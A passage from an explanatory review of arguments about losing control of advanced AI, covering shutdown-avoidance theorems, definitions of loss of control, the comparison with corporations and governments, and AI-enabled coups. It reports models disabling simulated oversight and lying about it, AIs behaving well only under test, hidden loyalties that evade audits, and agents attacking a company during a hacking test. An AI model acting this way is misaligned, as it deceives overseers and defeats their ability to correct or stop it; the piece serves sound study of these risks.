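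Misalignment alone doesn't close this gap. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be a threat, an AI would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else so much that it outweighed the loss. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. He thinks systems trained on much of what people have written are unlikely to take instructions so literally.

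A model's answers to moral questions are weak evidence of how it would act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. They could probably have explained, if asked, why this was wrong. The tests show that moral understanding doesn't guarantee moral conduct, but because the instruction encouraged this behavior, they don't show that models would behave this way unprompted.

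Thorstad also challenges a set of mathematical theorems, the best known of which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a toy version, an AI can either shut down or enter a room and choose between two outcomes, A and B. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three results in six orders. Shutdown is worth the most in two of them, so the AI stays on in the other four. If the room held nine outcomes, shutdown would come first in only a tenth of the orders. In this sense, most sets of values favour staying on, because shutting down rules out every other outcome.

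Thorstad responds by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an AI can never leave. In one state the AI counts sheep, and the others are similar. If Dreamland has ten states and replaces shutdown in the toy example, the same counting method puts the best outcome in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. If the method is sound, developers can make most AIs harmless by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible AI would treat all ten states as equivalent, counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the original example too.

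He also objects that training doesn't assign values at random. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would turn them into a criminal, but people don't become decent by chance. This is his best point against the theorems, though it depends on training being fairly good at instilling the values developers intend. Step 3 of the standard case is the claim that it isn't, and no theorem about shuffled values can settle that question.

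Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. He treats power as the range of results that an agent can bring about, with whatever probabilities, and proves that an agent with unknown goals will tend to prefer more of it, under several precise definitions of "more". But many options can't be ranked by power in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one of its choice to a quarter, leaving the others at a twelfth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest will choose the first option, while an agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, because a quarter is more than a ninth. We can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing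 something about its goals.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids the question of how goals are distributed by starting from goals that take time to achieve. An AI meant to run a factory for ten years does worse at that goal if someone switches it off in the third year, whatever other goals it might have. This gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, but the paper describes such a reason as "an incentive, not a prediction", because the AI may care more about obeying its operators than about the factory.

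Experiments haven't settled the matter either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. It rates loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence. The ability most relevant to whether people could kill an AI is autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself without help. The paper rates this "speculative", because one study pointed towards it and the other against it. The models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones are far more capable. None of the studies closely resembled real use.

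So the argument about killing and overthrowing can't settle steps 3 and 4. It does affect them indirectly, because an AI's chance of success changes what is worth attempting. Carlsmith made this point in a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which assumes that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had at least some realistic chance of success. Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It may predict little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get much of it.

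Like the officer deciding whether to join a revolt, an AI considering a bid for power has to be more confident of winning if it has more to lose from failure. If people can't kill it, copies that survive a failed attempt can try again. That might reduce the loss from failure until it is no larger than the gain from success, and a 50% chance of success would then be enough. An AI that doesn't want power would still have no reason to try.

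### What counts as losing control

Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI have to assess four kinds of large-scale risk, and losing control of a model is among them. The code's definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. However, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the literature for a definition that policymakers could use and found no consensus.

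In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, which requires that one or more systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plans on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and so between an AI that is hard to stop and one that nobody can stop.

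These definitions are about control over an AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from people's control over their own lives, which it defines as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer who controls his fields well will still go hungry after a great harvest if he can't cook. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and an AI far less capable than a superintelligence could cause the loss. One group can also lose control while another keeps it.

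The choice of definition decides which cases count:

| Definition | Rogue AI hidden on rented servers | General whose AI army obeys him | Country that can't afford to switch its AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Yes, if the results could be catastrophic | No, because he constrains it | Only if oversight fails and the results could be catastrophic |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes, if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No, because he controls it | Set aside as "passive" loss of control |
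| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for people whose goals it can frustrate | Yes for his subjects, no for him | Yes, if people can no longer choose and reach their own goals |

The argument about killing and overthrowing applies to the rogue AI and the general's army. The country's problem is different because its people still have a working off switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as loss of control if there is no clear path to regaining it.

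### When people can't afford to stop an AI

Most of the argument so far has been about whether an AI depends on people. People who depend on an AI may also be unable to stop it, because stopping it would cut off something they need. The AI doesn't have to be misaligned, hide or copy itself for this to happen.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how such dependence could grow. A company lets AI write its emails, then run its projects, then manage whole departments and supply chains. Its competitors do the same, and a firm that keeps human managers falls behind. Business becomes so fast and complicated that only more AI can keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Armies face the same pressure, since a force without AI would lose to one that had it. Each decision saves time or money, and nobody decides to hand over authority. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the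 result to a power grid, which a country could not shut off without immense harm.

A government should stop an AI only if the expected harm from leaving it running exceeds the cost of stopping it. If *D* is the cost of stopping it, *H* the harm from a disaster, and *q* the probability that the AI will cause one if left running, then *qH* must exceed *D*, so *q* must exceed *D*/*H*. Suppose that a disaster would cost ten years of national income. If stopping the AI costs a week's income, the government should act once the probability of disaster passes about 0.2 per cent. If the country relies on the AI so heavily that stopping it costs a year's income, the threshold is 10 per cent. The AI may be no safer than before, but the probability of disaster must now be about fifty times higher to justify stopping it. A misaligned AI could exploit this by making itself useful and giving no cause for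 alarm.

Dependence on an AI can also protect it, as patronage protected La Boétie's tyrant. If an AI ran a country's payments, hospitals and food deliveries, nearly everyone would have something to lose if it were removed. A country that stopped its AI would also fall behind any rival that kept its own running, so each might wait for the others to go first.

There is some evidence that relying on AI weakens skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of clinicians who had used AI to help find tumours. Three months after the AI was introduced, their detection rate without it had dropped by six percentage points. In another experiment, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took more effort. These are modest effects on single tasks, and the clinicians could still find tumours without AI.

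A society can rely on AI in general without relying on any one system. President Reagan could dismiss the striking air traffic controllers because he had other people to put in the towers. A hospital that stopped trusting one model could switch to another developer's, or go back to the previous year's version. Switching wouldn't help if all the available models shared the same fault, or if it took months and the danger was immediate.

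Engineers deliberately cut off parts of a power grid and have plans for restarting all of it after a collapse, so the comparison with a grid is less bleak than it first appears. Organisations could prepare in a similar way to work without AI. One proposal in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is for "reliance drills", exercises that check whether employees have come to depend on AI too much.

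## The case that an AI would be no harder to stop than a powerful organisation

People rely on large companies for electricity, food and medicine, yet governments still fine these companies, break them up and close them. Some critics of the argument that humans could lose control of AI think an advanced AI would be about as hard to stop. They compare it with existing organisations, which are powerful and pursue their own goals but have not ended the world. Others think an AI would be easier to stop than a state, because it runs on machines that other people own and can examine.

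### The comparison with corporations

*An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) describes corporations as artificial agents that already share the world with people. A corporation owns property, makes plans and acts on them. Kuipers called corporations potentially immortal because they have no fixed lifespan, but "not invulnerable", since they can run out of money or be defeated by a rival. He thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, and worried more that corporations would subjugate people by influencing the laws meant to restrain them.

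Ten years later, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts used corporations to test the case for AI risk. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) starts from a short version of the standard case, in which AI systems more capable than the best humans pursue disastrous goals and take control of the future. They might take control quickly, through brilliant inventions and schemes, or slowly, by accumulating resources.

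She then replaced "AI systems" with "corporations" and changed almost nothing else. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals humanity would want, and one that pursued only revenue might be useful for years while it gathered the means to do great harm. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. By the same reasoning, we should expect corporations to take control of the future from humanity.

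Hardly anyone expects corporations to cause an existential catastrophe. Grace granted that the argument for existential risk from AI also points to real problems with corporations, but wrote that "we do not generally consider such issues existentially deadly". An argument that leads to a false conclusion about corporations can't by itself establish the same conclusion about AI.

She also anticipated the reply that corporations are safer because they "are made of humans so can be somewhat reined in", or because they aren't clever or consistent enough to be dangerous. She didn't deny this, but argued that if one of these reasons explains why corporations haven't destroyed the world, the case for AI risk has to include it as a premise, and its defenders have to show that AI would be different.

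The argument about killing and overthrowing tries to distinguish an AI from a corporation. Under premises 3 and 4, an AI does its own work and its copies don't defect, so it wouldn't rely on people through whom others could restrain it, as a corporation does. Grace's objection therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that the standard case needs either this argument or a strong claim about intelligence. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", though she couldn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

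### What a corporation can't do

Yudkowsky had answered the comparison some years earlier in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI and mathematics. He agreed that corporations can plan, understand people and deceive them, but thought they were superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing designs much better airliners than any one of its engineers could, because different people can work on the wings, the engines and the software.

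Strategy is harder to divide among many people. Yudkowsky imagined a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010, when the best humans could still beat any computer. The company could pick its strongest player, but thousands of colleagues would add little, and the world champion would win. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move, and won. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing airliners, so a company is often less shrewd than its cleverest employee.

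A simple calculation shows why adding people helps so little. Suppose each person in a company independently proposes one idea for solving a problem, and the company can always recognise the best one. If the ideas' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 ideas will score about 125 on average, the best of 10,000 about 139 and the best of a million about 149. Going from 100 people to a million raises the best score by only about a fifth. Real companies do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers overlook good ideas.

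The same limit would apply to Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, and copies of one model might do even worse because they would tend to have the same ideas. They would be an enormous workforce but might plan no better than a good general. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would avoid this limit because it could use extra computing power to become a larger mind, instead of adding more minds that have to explain things to each other.

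That is one of several differences he lists between a corporation and his standard example of a misaligned AI, which wants only to make paperclips. Most of them concern intelligence, and an AI with only human-level ability would lack some of them:

| How the AI differs from a corporation | What the difference concerns | Would a human-level AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| It improves its own basic ways of thinking | Intelligence | Partly, by doing AI research |
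| It turns more computing power into one larger mind | Intelligence | No |
| It thinks much faster than people | Speed | Yes, on fast enough hardware |
| It invents technologies and tactics that no human has imagined | Intelligence | Only as often as human inventors do |
| It gets far ahead of rival AI projects | Intelligence and speed | Probably not |
| It runs copies of itself that cooperate perfectly | Dependence on people | Yes, if premise 4 is true |
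| It is willing to kill everyone | Goals and dependence on people | Only if it is badly misaligned |

The last difference involves more than goals, because a corporation would also depend on its staff to go along with such a plan. Yudkowsky points out that even the employees of tobacco companies, which have sold products that kill their customers, might balk at being turned into paperclips. The law can also punish the individuals who run a corporation. A chief executive who orders a rival's murder may go to prison, and would receive only part of the company's gain. An AI that did its own work would have no executives for a court to threaten, and this would be true even if it were no cleverer than a person.

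The claim that an organisation could work without people is disputed. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who expect AI to dissolve human institutions, and deny that it promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, an AI that ran a government would still need officials, and they might not obey it.

Speed could matter even if the AI had no other advantage. Hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster, so a corporation moves at human speed, and governments can usually keep up with it. OpenAI's staff and investors took about five days to reverse Sam Altman's dismissal. In that time, an AI running at fifty times human speed, the rate Dean forecast for 2027, would have had more than eight months' worth of thinking time. But thinking faster doesn't make chips arrive sooner or concrete set faster, so speed would help an AI more in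 an argument or a cyberattack than in building power stations.

It is also hard for corporations to grow. The largest employs about one person in 4,000 and has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else combined. As a company grows, it has to spend more effort coordinating its employees. An AI could grow by acquiring chips and starting more copies of itself, which would need no training. This is a good reply to Grace, as long as the AI can get the chips. Factories make a limited number of them, and the factory owners can refuse to sell.

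An AI would also have rivals. Yudkowsky writes that a corporation has to deal with competitors, governments and trading partners that are as clever and as fast as it is. An AI might be in the same position at first, because its opponents would have AI too. A modern soldier is much better armed than Francisco Pizarro and his 168 men were when they captured the Inca emperor in 1532, but can't conquer a city alone, because other people's weapons have improved as well. Yudkowsky replies that an AI might improve itself so quickly that a two-month lead over the next project would be decisive. That depends on how much an AI gains from each improvement, and the history of corporations offers little guidance because they can't redesign their employees' brains.

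### The record of governments

Governments are a better comparison than corporations, because the most powerful AI would presumably resemble the most powerful organisations. Walmart's annual sales are only about a tenth of what the United States government spends. Corporations also owe some of their good behaviour to governments, which would not let a company build its own nuclear arsenal.

Governments have a much worse record. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and several states have arsenals that could kill far more. But no government has ever ruled the whole world, and none has lasted forever.

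People have so far managed to stop or outlast every government that tried to dominate them. But stopping Nazi Germany took a war that killed tens of millions of people. Even if an AI were no harder to stop than the worst governments, people could suffer terribly before they stopped it.

Governments may have avoided worse harm partly because their officials don't all make the same mistakes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. An AI in his post might have made the same decision. But if copies of the same model had also filled every post above his, the others would probably have repeated any mistake it made.

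### Would a cleverer AI be more powerful?

The intelligence half of Yudkowsky's reply assumes that being much more intelligent would make an AI much more powerful. Grace doubted this. She cited an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and noted that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She also responded to the objection that humans may be too alike for such comparisons to be informative, saying that the gap between human beginners and champions at chess is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

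The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, argued that power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. On this view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and physicists don't run the world despite their intelligence. Patel added that intelligence matters more for nations than for individuals. The engineer Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete other companies, and doesn't expect one AI to outwit everybody.

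A reader commented on the essay that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and transfer memories. That makes a large AI more like a whole society, such as eighteenth-century Britain, than a single inventor like Trevithick. It could have the benefits of a clever society without persuading anyone to join it. But it would still need other people's trust for whatever it couldn't do alone, much as La Boétie argued that rulers depend on their subjects' cooperation.

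The best-known argument that capability doesn't automatically bring power comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They distinguish an AI's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power to affect the world. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume a more capable AI will become more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation can prevent this. For instance, an AI that knows how to run a bank still can't run one unless somebody gives it access to the accounts.

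Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that many of the limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". An AI that redesigned itself to be cleverer would still need permission, money and access, so they don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself repeatedly.

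An AI could get round many of these limits by persuading the people who enforce them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that better AI will improve people's abilities too. This answer works better for forecasting than for persuasion, because forecasters can consult an AI before every prediction, while a bank clerk who is being deceived may not realise he needs help.

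*AI is not normal technology* (2026) also questions the comparison with earlier technologies, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with what came before. Gradual change doesn't guarantee that external limits will hold either, since companies could hand control to AI one department at a time, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Those limits depend on people being willing to keep them even when removing them would save money.

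### Are machines more fragile than states?

People can cut off an AI's electricity, and a data centre that loses its supply can usually run for a few minutes on batteries and perhaps a day or two on stored diesel. A nation's people can hold out for much longer without normal supplies. Leningrad withstood a siege for 872 days, though hundreds of thousands of its people starved. A data centre also needs cooling and replacement chips, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued that an AI would depend on people for the physical labour involved.

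Machines are more fragile than states in that they stop when the power is cut, but they are also more durable because a power cut leaves the weights intact. Anyone who restores the power can start the copies again, whereas a starved garrison can't be brought back.

A new AI also has no territory, army or loyal citizens. Grace imagined a world in which AIs compete for power but can't own property or vote, are rarely paid and face general suspicion. These AIs are very persuasive, so there is a constant danger that people will give them power, but most people understand what the AIs want and refuse. This picture is reasonable for AIs that everyone knows are hostile, but it doesn't fit an AI that a company trusts with its accounts, or one that works through the front companies Karnofsky described.

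A rapid rise to power can start from a weak position. In March 1917 Lenin was in exile in Zurich, and by November he was head of the Russian government. He needed a party, soldiers and an unpopular government to overthrow. An AI that took the same route would need human followers, who might later desert it.

Perhaps there would be no single AI to fight. Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, argues in *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* that today's AI is "a pool of resources, not a thing". Companies combine many models for different purposes, and he sees no distinct entity among them. Such a pool has no interest in its own survival. But a company can build from it an agent that keeps records, makes plans and works towards a goal for months, and that agent might resist being interrupted even though the separate models would not.

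### Inspecting and altering an AI

A developer can examine and change every number in its model, whereas a dictator can't read his generals' minds. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose emphasised this advantage in their essay *AI is easy to control*. Pope and Belrose put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1 per cent, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), a response by the researcher Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic.

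Developers can also run the same model through thousands of experiments, while a dictator may get only one chance to find out whether a general is loyal. If a model misbehaves in one situation in a thousand, a developer who tests it in 5,000 situations chosen at random has a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. But if the model could recognise tests and behaved well in all of them, running more tests would not reveal the misbehaviour.

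Looking inside the model might reveal what tests miss, if researchers knew what to look for. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that there is a "huge gap" between having a model's weights and understanding what happens inside it. It agrees that people could probably work this out eventually, but raises the concern that research is too slow. Being able to inspect and alter an AI is an advantage over dealing with a human organisation, but developers can do so only while the AI is on their machines. They can't retrain a stolen copy that someone else is running.

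Narayanan and Kapoor don't think people need to understand an AI fully to restrain it. They distinguish alignment, giving an AI the right goals, from control, preventing it from doing serious harm whatever its goals. In the guide they say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The measures in *AI as Normal Technology* include auditing, monitoring and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs. An AI that writes invoices, for example, could read the price list but not make payments. Another measure is the circuit breaker, which halts a system automatically when something looks wrong, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast.

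Narayanan and Kapoor also think an AI would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This would expose an AI that took its instructions too literally or lacked common sense, but it would be much less likely to expose one that behaved well because it was waiting for a better opportunity. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for before and after they release a model.

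*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough. One reason to doubt it is that control only works if companies use it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the test reckless in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He thinks the AI companies can't build a superintelligence and that the danger comes from their carelessness. If he is right about the carelessness, the argument for control is also weaker, because the same companies would have to maintain the audits and circuit breakers for years, even when competitors were gaining on them.

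### Defences that don't depend on stopping the AI

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) argues against relying on hardware controls to stop dangerous AI. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the paper says AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. The basic methods are widely known, and models whose weights anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. The argument is about people who misuse AI, but it also matters for rogue AI. Even if a government destroyed every copy of one dangerous model, someone else might soon build or release an equally capable one.

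Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, began to spread across the internet, software companies fixed the flaws that worms exploited and paid people to report new ones. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar work to protect hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material.

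Resilience could leave an AI with fewer ways to gain power, though it wouldn't kill or overthrow the AI. It would help most against an AI with roughly human abilities, which would have to rely on known weaknesses. A superintelligence might find weaknesses that nobody had thought to protect. Resilience also requires many companies and public bodies to work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the United States government isn't known for being good at this.

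## Human rulers who no longer need other people

The general with a million obedient AI copies could stop depending on people even if no AI rebelled. Some writers think the argument about killing and overthrowing applies first to rulers like him, and that a president or chief executive could become almost impossible to remove before any rogue AI did.

### Coups without soldiers

The most detailed case for this view is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on AI strategy. The report argues that a small group or even one person could overthrow the government of an established democracy with AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No army has such robots yet.

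Replacing soldiers matters most because of how coups work. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's study of military coups. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a crisis most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters seize a radio station and a few important buildings to convince everyone else that they have already won. Davidson thought a tenth of the armed forces could be enough if the rest did nothing.

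In a mature democracy plotters rarely find even that tenth, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A robot built to obey the president would not have that loyalty. It would also lack an officer's personal reasons to hesitate, such as a career to protect or relatives in the crowd.

Forethought describes how an army might acquire such robots without anyone planning a coup. During a confrontation with a rival power, the army buys them in a hurry. The president, citing his role as commander-in-chief, wants them to follow his orders. The manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the president, but nobody decides which comes first, so they carry out some illegal orders. To prevent this, the robots would have to sometimes refuse an order even when a general insists it is legal. Officers may not want machines to make that judgement. *AI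 Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also questions whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can leave room for disobedience.

Officials can obstruct a ruler too, by delaying, leaking or resigning. Spying on the public also used to take many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and even more informers for a population of 16 million. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance.

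After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to do the work of anyone who went on strike, and then to replace the allies who had helped him. In selectorate theory's terms, his winning coalition (the people whose support he needs to stay in power) could shrink to the few who can change the AI's instructions. He would no longer have to pay generals and businessmen to stay loyal.

### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

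An AI could also appear to serve an army while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this. He could replace his researchers with AI that obeyed him and order it to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him, which that model would pass on to its successor. The army might eventually buy robots designed by one of these models, and careful testing might not reveal that the robots were loyal to him.

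*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built to have a hidden loyalty of this kind. Auditors without access to the models' inner workings mostly missed the loyalty, even when they knew whom the models served. Checks of the training data, however, reliably found the samples that had caused it. These results support Forethought's recommendation that independent auditors see the training data as well as the finished model, though a chief executive with something to hide would have good reason to refuse.

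Someone could also seize power using AI that nobody else had. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI did most AI research, a head start of a few months might become an enormous lead, and a company would no longer need to give hundreds of researchers access to its best model. The few people who still had access could use it to plan a political campaign, hack an army's robots or design weapons for automated factories, where there would be no workers to report what was being made.

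OpenAI's staff were able to force the board to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to quit, because the company was worth little without them. If AI had been doing their work, the board could have let them leave. Having AI do the staff's work would also protect a chief executive whose employees discovered that he was planning a coup, because he could keep the company running if they quit.

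Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance to a takeover by AI itself. But he thinks extra work on preventing coups would do more good, because the problem has received less attention.

### The advantage of already being in power

In 2026 some writers on AI safety argued that existing heads of state have the easiest path to this kind of power. A president already has an army, while a company would have to build one without the government noticing. Once AI looked powerful enough to threaten the state, most officials would want it under the president's authority, to keep it away from foreign enemies and ambitious executives. Each step could be legal or nearly legal, giving potential opponents a reason to wait. Courts take months to rule and elections come years apart, so a fast-moving crisis might be over before either could restrain the president. China's leader faces fewer restraints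 to begin with.

For the same reason, anyone else who wanted power might try to work through the head of state. After 1945 the United States governed Japan through its emperor and civil service, which was far easier than governing Iraq after dismantling its state in 2003. A rogue AI might find it easier to persuade or deceive a president than to raise its own forces.

Military coups are very rare in stable democracies, but elected leaders sometimes remove the limits on their own power. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, a democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Other attempts fail because people refuse to help. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within hours, the legislators voted to end martial law. A commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag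 them out of the chamber, which robots that put the president's orders first might have obeyed.

### Slow armies and rival suppliers

Armies may take a long time to replace their soldiers with AI. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, notes that the US Army took twelve years to change its fitness test. AI has greatly increased the number of targets American forces can process in a day, but most of the drones in Ukraine still need human pilots. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Small drones struggle to carry the sensors and computing power they would need to navigate alone and tell friend from foe.

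Earlier technologies also spread slowly. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recalls that laser-guided bombs worked long before they became central to how American forces fought, though she contrasts AI with technologies that stalled in this way. Spending on military AI is growing quickly from a low base. Harvard's Belfer Center cites estimates of $9.2 billion worldwide in 2023 and $38.8 billion by 2028. By comparison, Congress appropriated about $1 trillion for American defence in 2026.

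But this slowness may not last in an emergency. Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to reduce most of the barriers, though the United States would still struggle to make enough drones and fit them into its forces. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but it has since done so in as little as two weeks. An army under that kind of pressure is unlikely to spend months checking its robots for hidden loyalties. A coup also wouldn't require a fully automated army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep the others from intervening.

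Armies also have reason to be careful, because a weapon that obeys the wrong person endangers them. Forethought accepts that armies will examine military AI closely, but worries that leaders who fear losing a war will dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative. Governments can weaken scrutiny in peacetime too. According to Steckler, the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 per cent and the office's budget by 80 per cent in a May 2025 memorandum.

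Competition between suppliers offers some protection. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. Manufacturers need soldiers to operate their weapons, and several manufacturers would have to conspire. Robots would remove the need for soldiers, and protection would then depend largely on the number of suppliers. Forethought recommends that armies buy robots from several suppliers and that those suppliers use AI from different developers. Otherwise one developer could put the same hidden loyalty into all of the robots.

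Even then, a few suppliers might not be enough. Suppose three companies each provide a third of an army's robots. A hidden loyalty in one company's robots would give a plotter a third of the force, more than three times what Davidson thought might be sufficient. An army would need at least eleven equal suppliers to keep each one's share below a tenth. With fewer, the other robots would have to actively resist the coup, so programming them to do nothing in a constitutional crisis would help the plotter. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) makes a similar point about computing systems, that dividing them is useful only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery.

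Forethought also recommends that no one person should command enough robots to stage a coup, and that robots should have a remote off switch that doesn't rely on their own judgement. It admits that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. The protections might still deter people who would seize power only if it were easy.

### States that can do without their citizens

People could also lose their influence over a government without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to grant rights. Kulveit and colleagues give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies whose investment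 in education helped turn them into democracies about two generations later.

If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and use AI to police its citizens, so it would lose less by ignoring them. If half of all workers refused to pay tax, a government that relied on workers for 80 per cent of its revenue would lose 40 per cent of its income, while one that relied on them for 10 per cent would lose only 5 per cent. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and carry them out, and voters would find it harder to understand or influence what the government did.

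Rulers could stop needing other people without anyone wanting that outcome, because states face the competitive pressure to automate that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Kulveit and colleagues think citizens might remain rich while losing political influence. In the worst case, citizens could lose their freedom and the means to support themselves.

A state that needs its people won't necessarily treat them well. Stalin's Soviet Union depended on its citizens' labour and military service as much as any democracy did. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763, long before it held elections. But even Stalin needed enough people alive and willing to work, so the argument is more convincing as an account of what limits a government's cruelty than of why some countries became democracies.

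### The evidence from oil

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. These governments can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy. If they also tend to be less democratic, that suggests governments listen to citizens partly because they need tax revenue.

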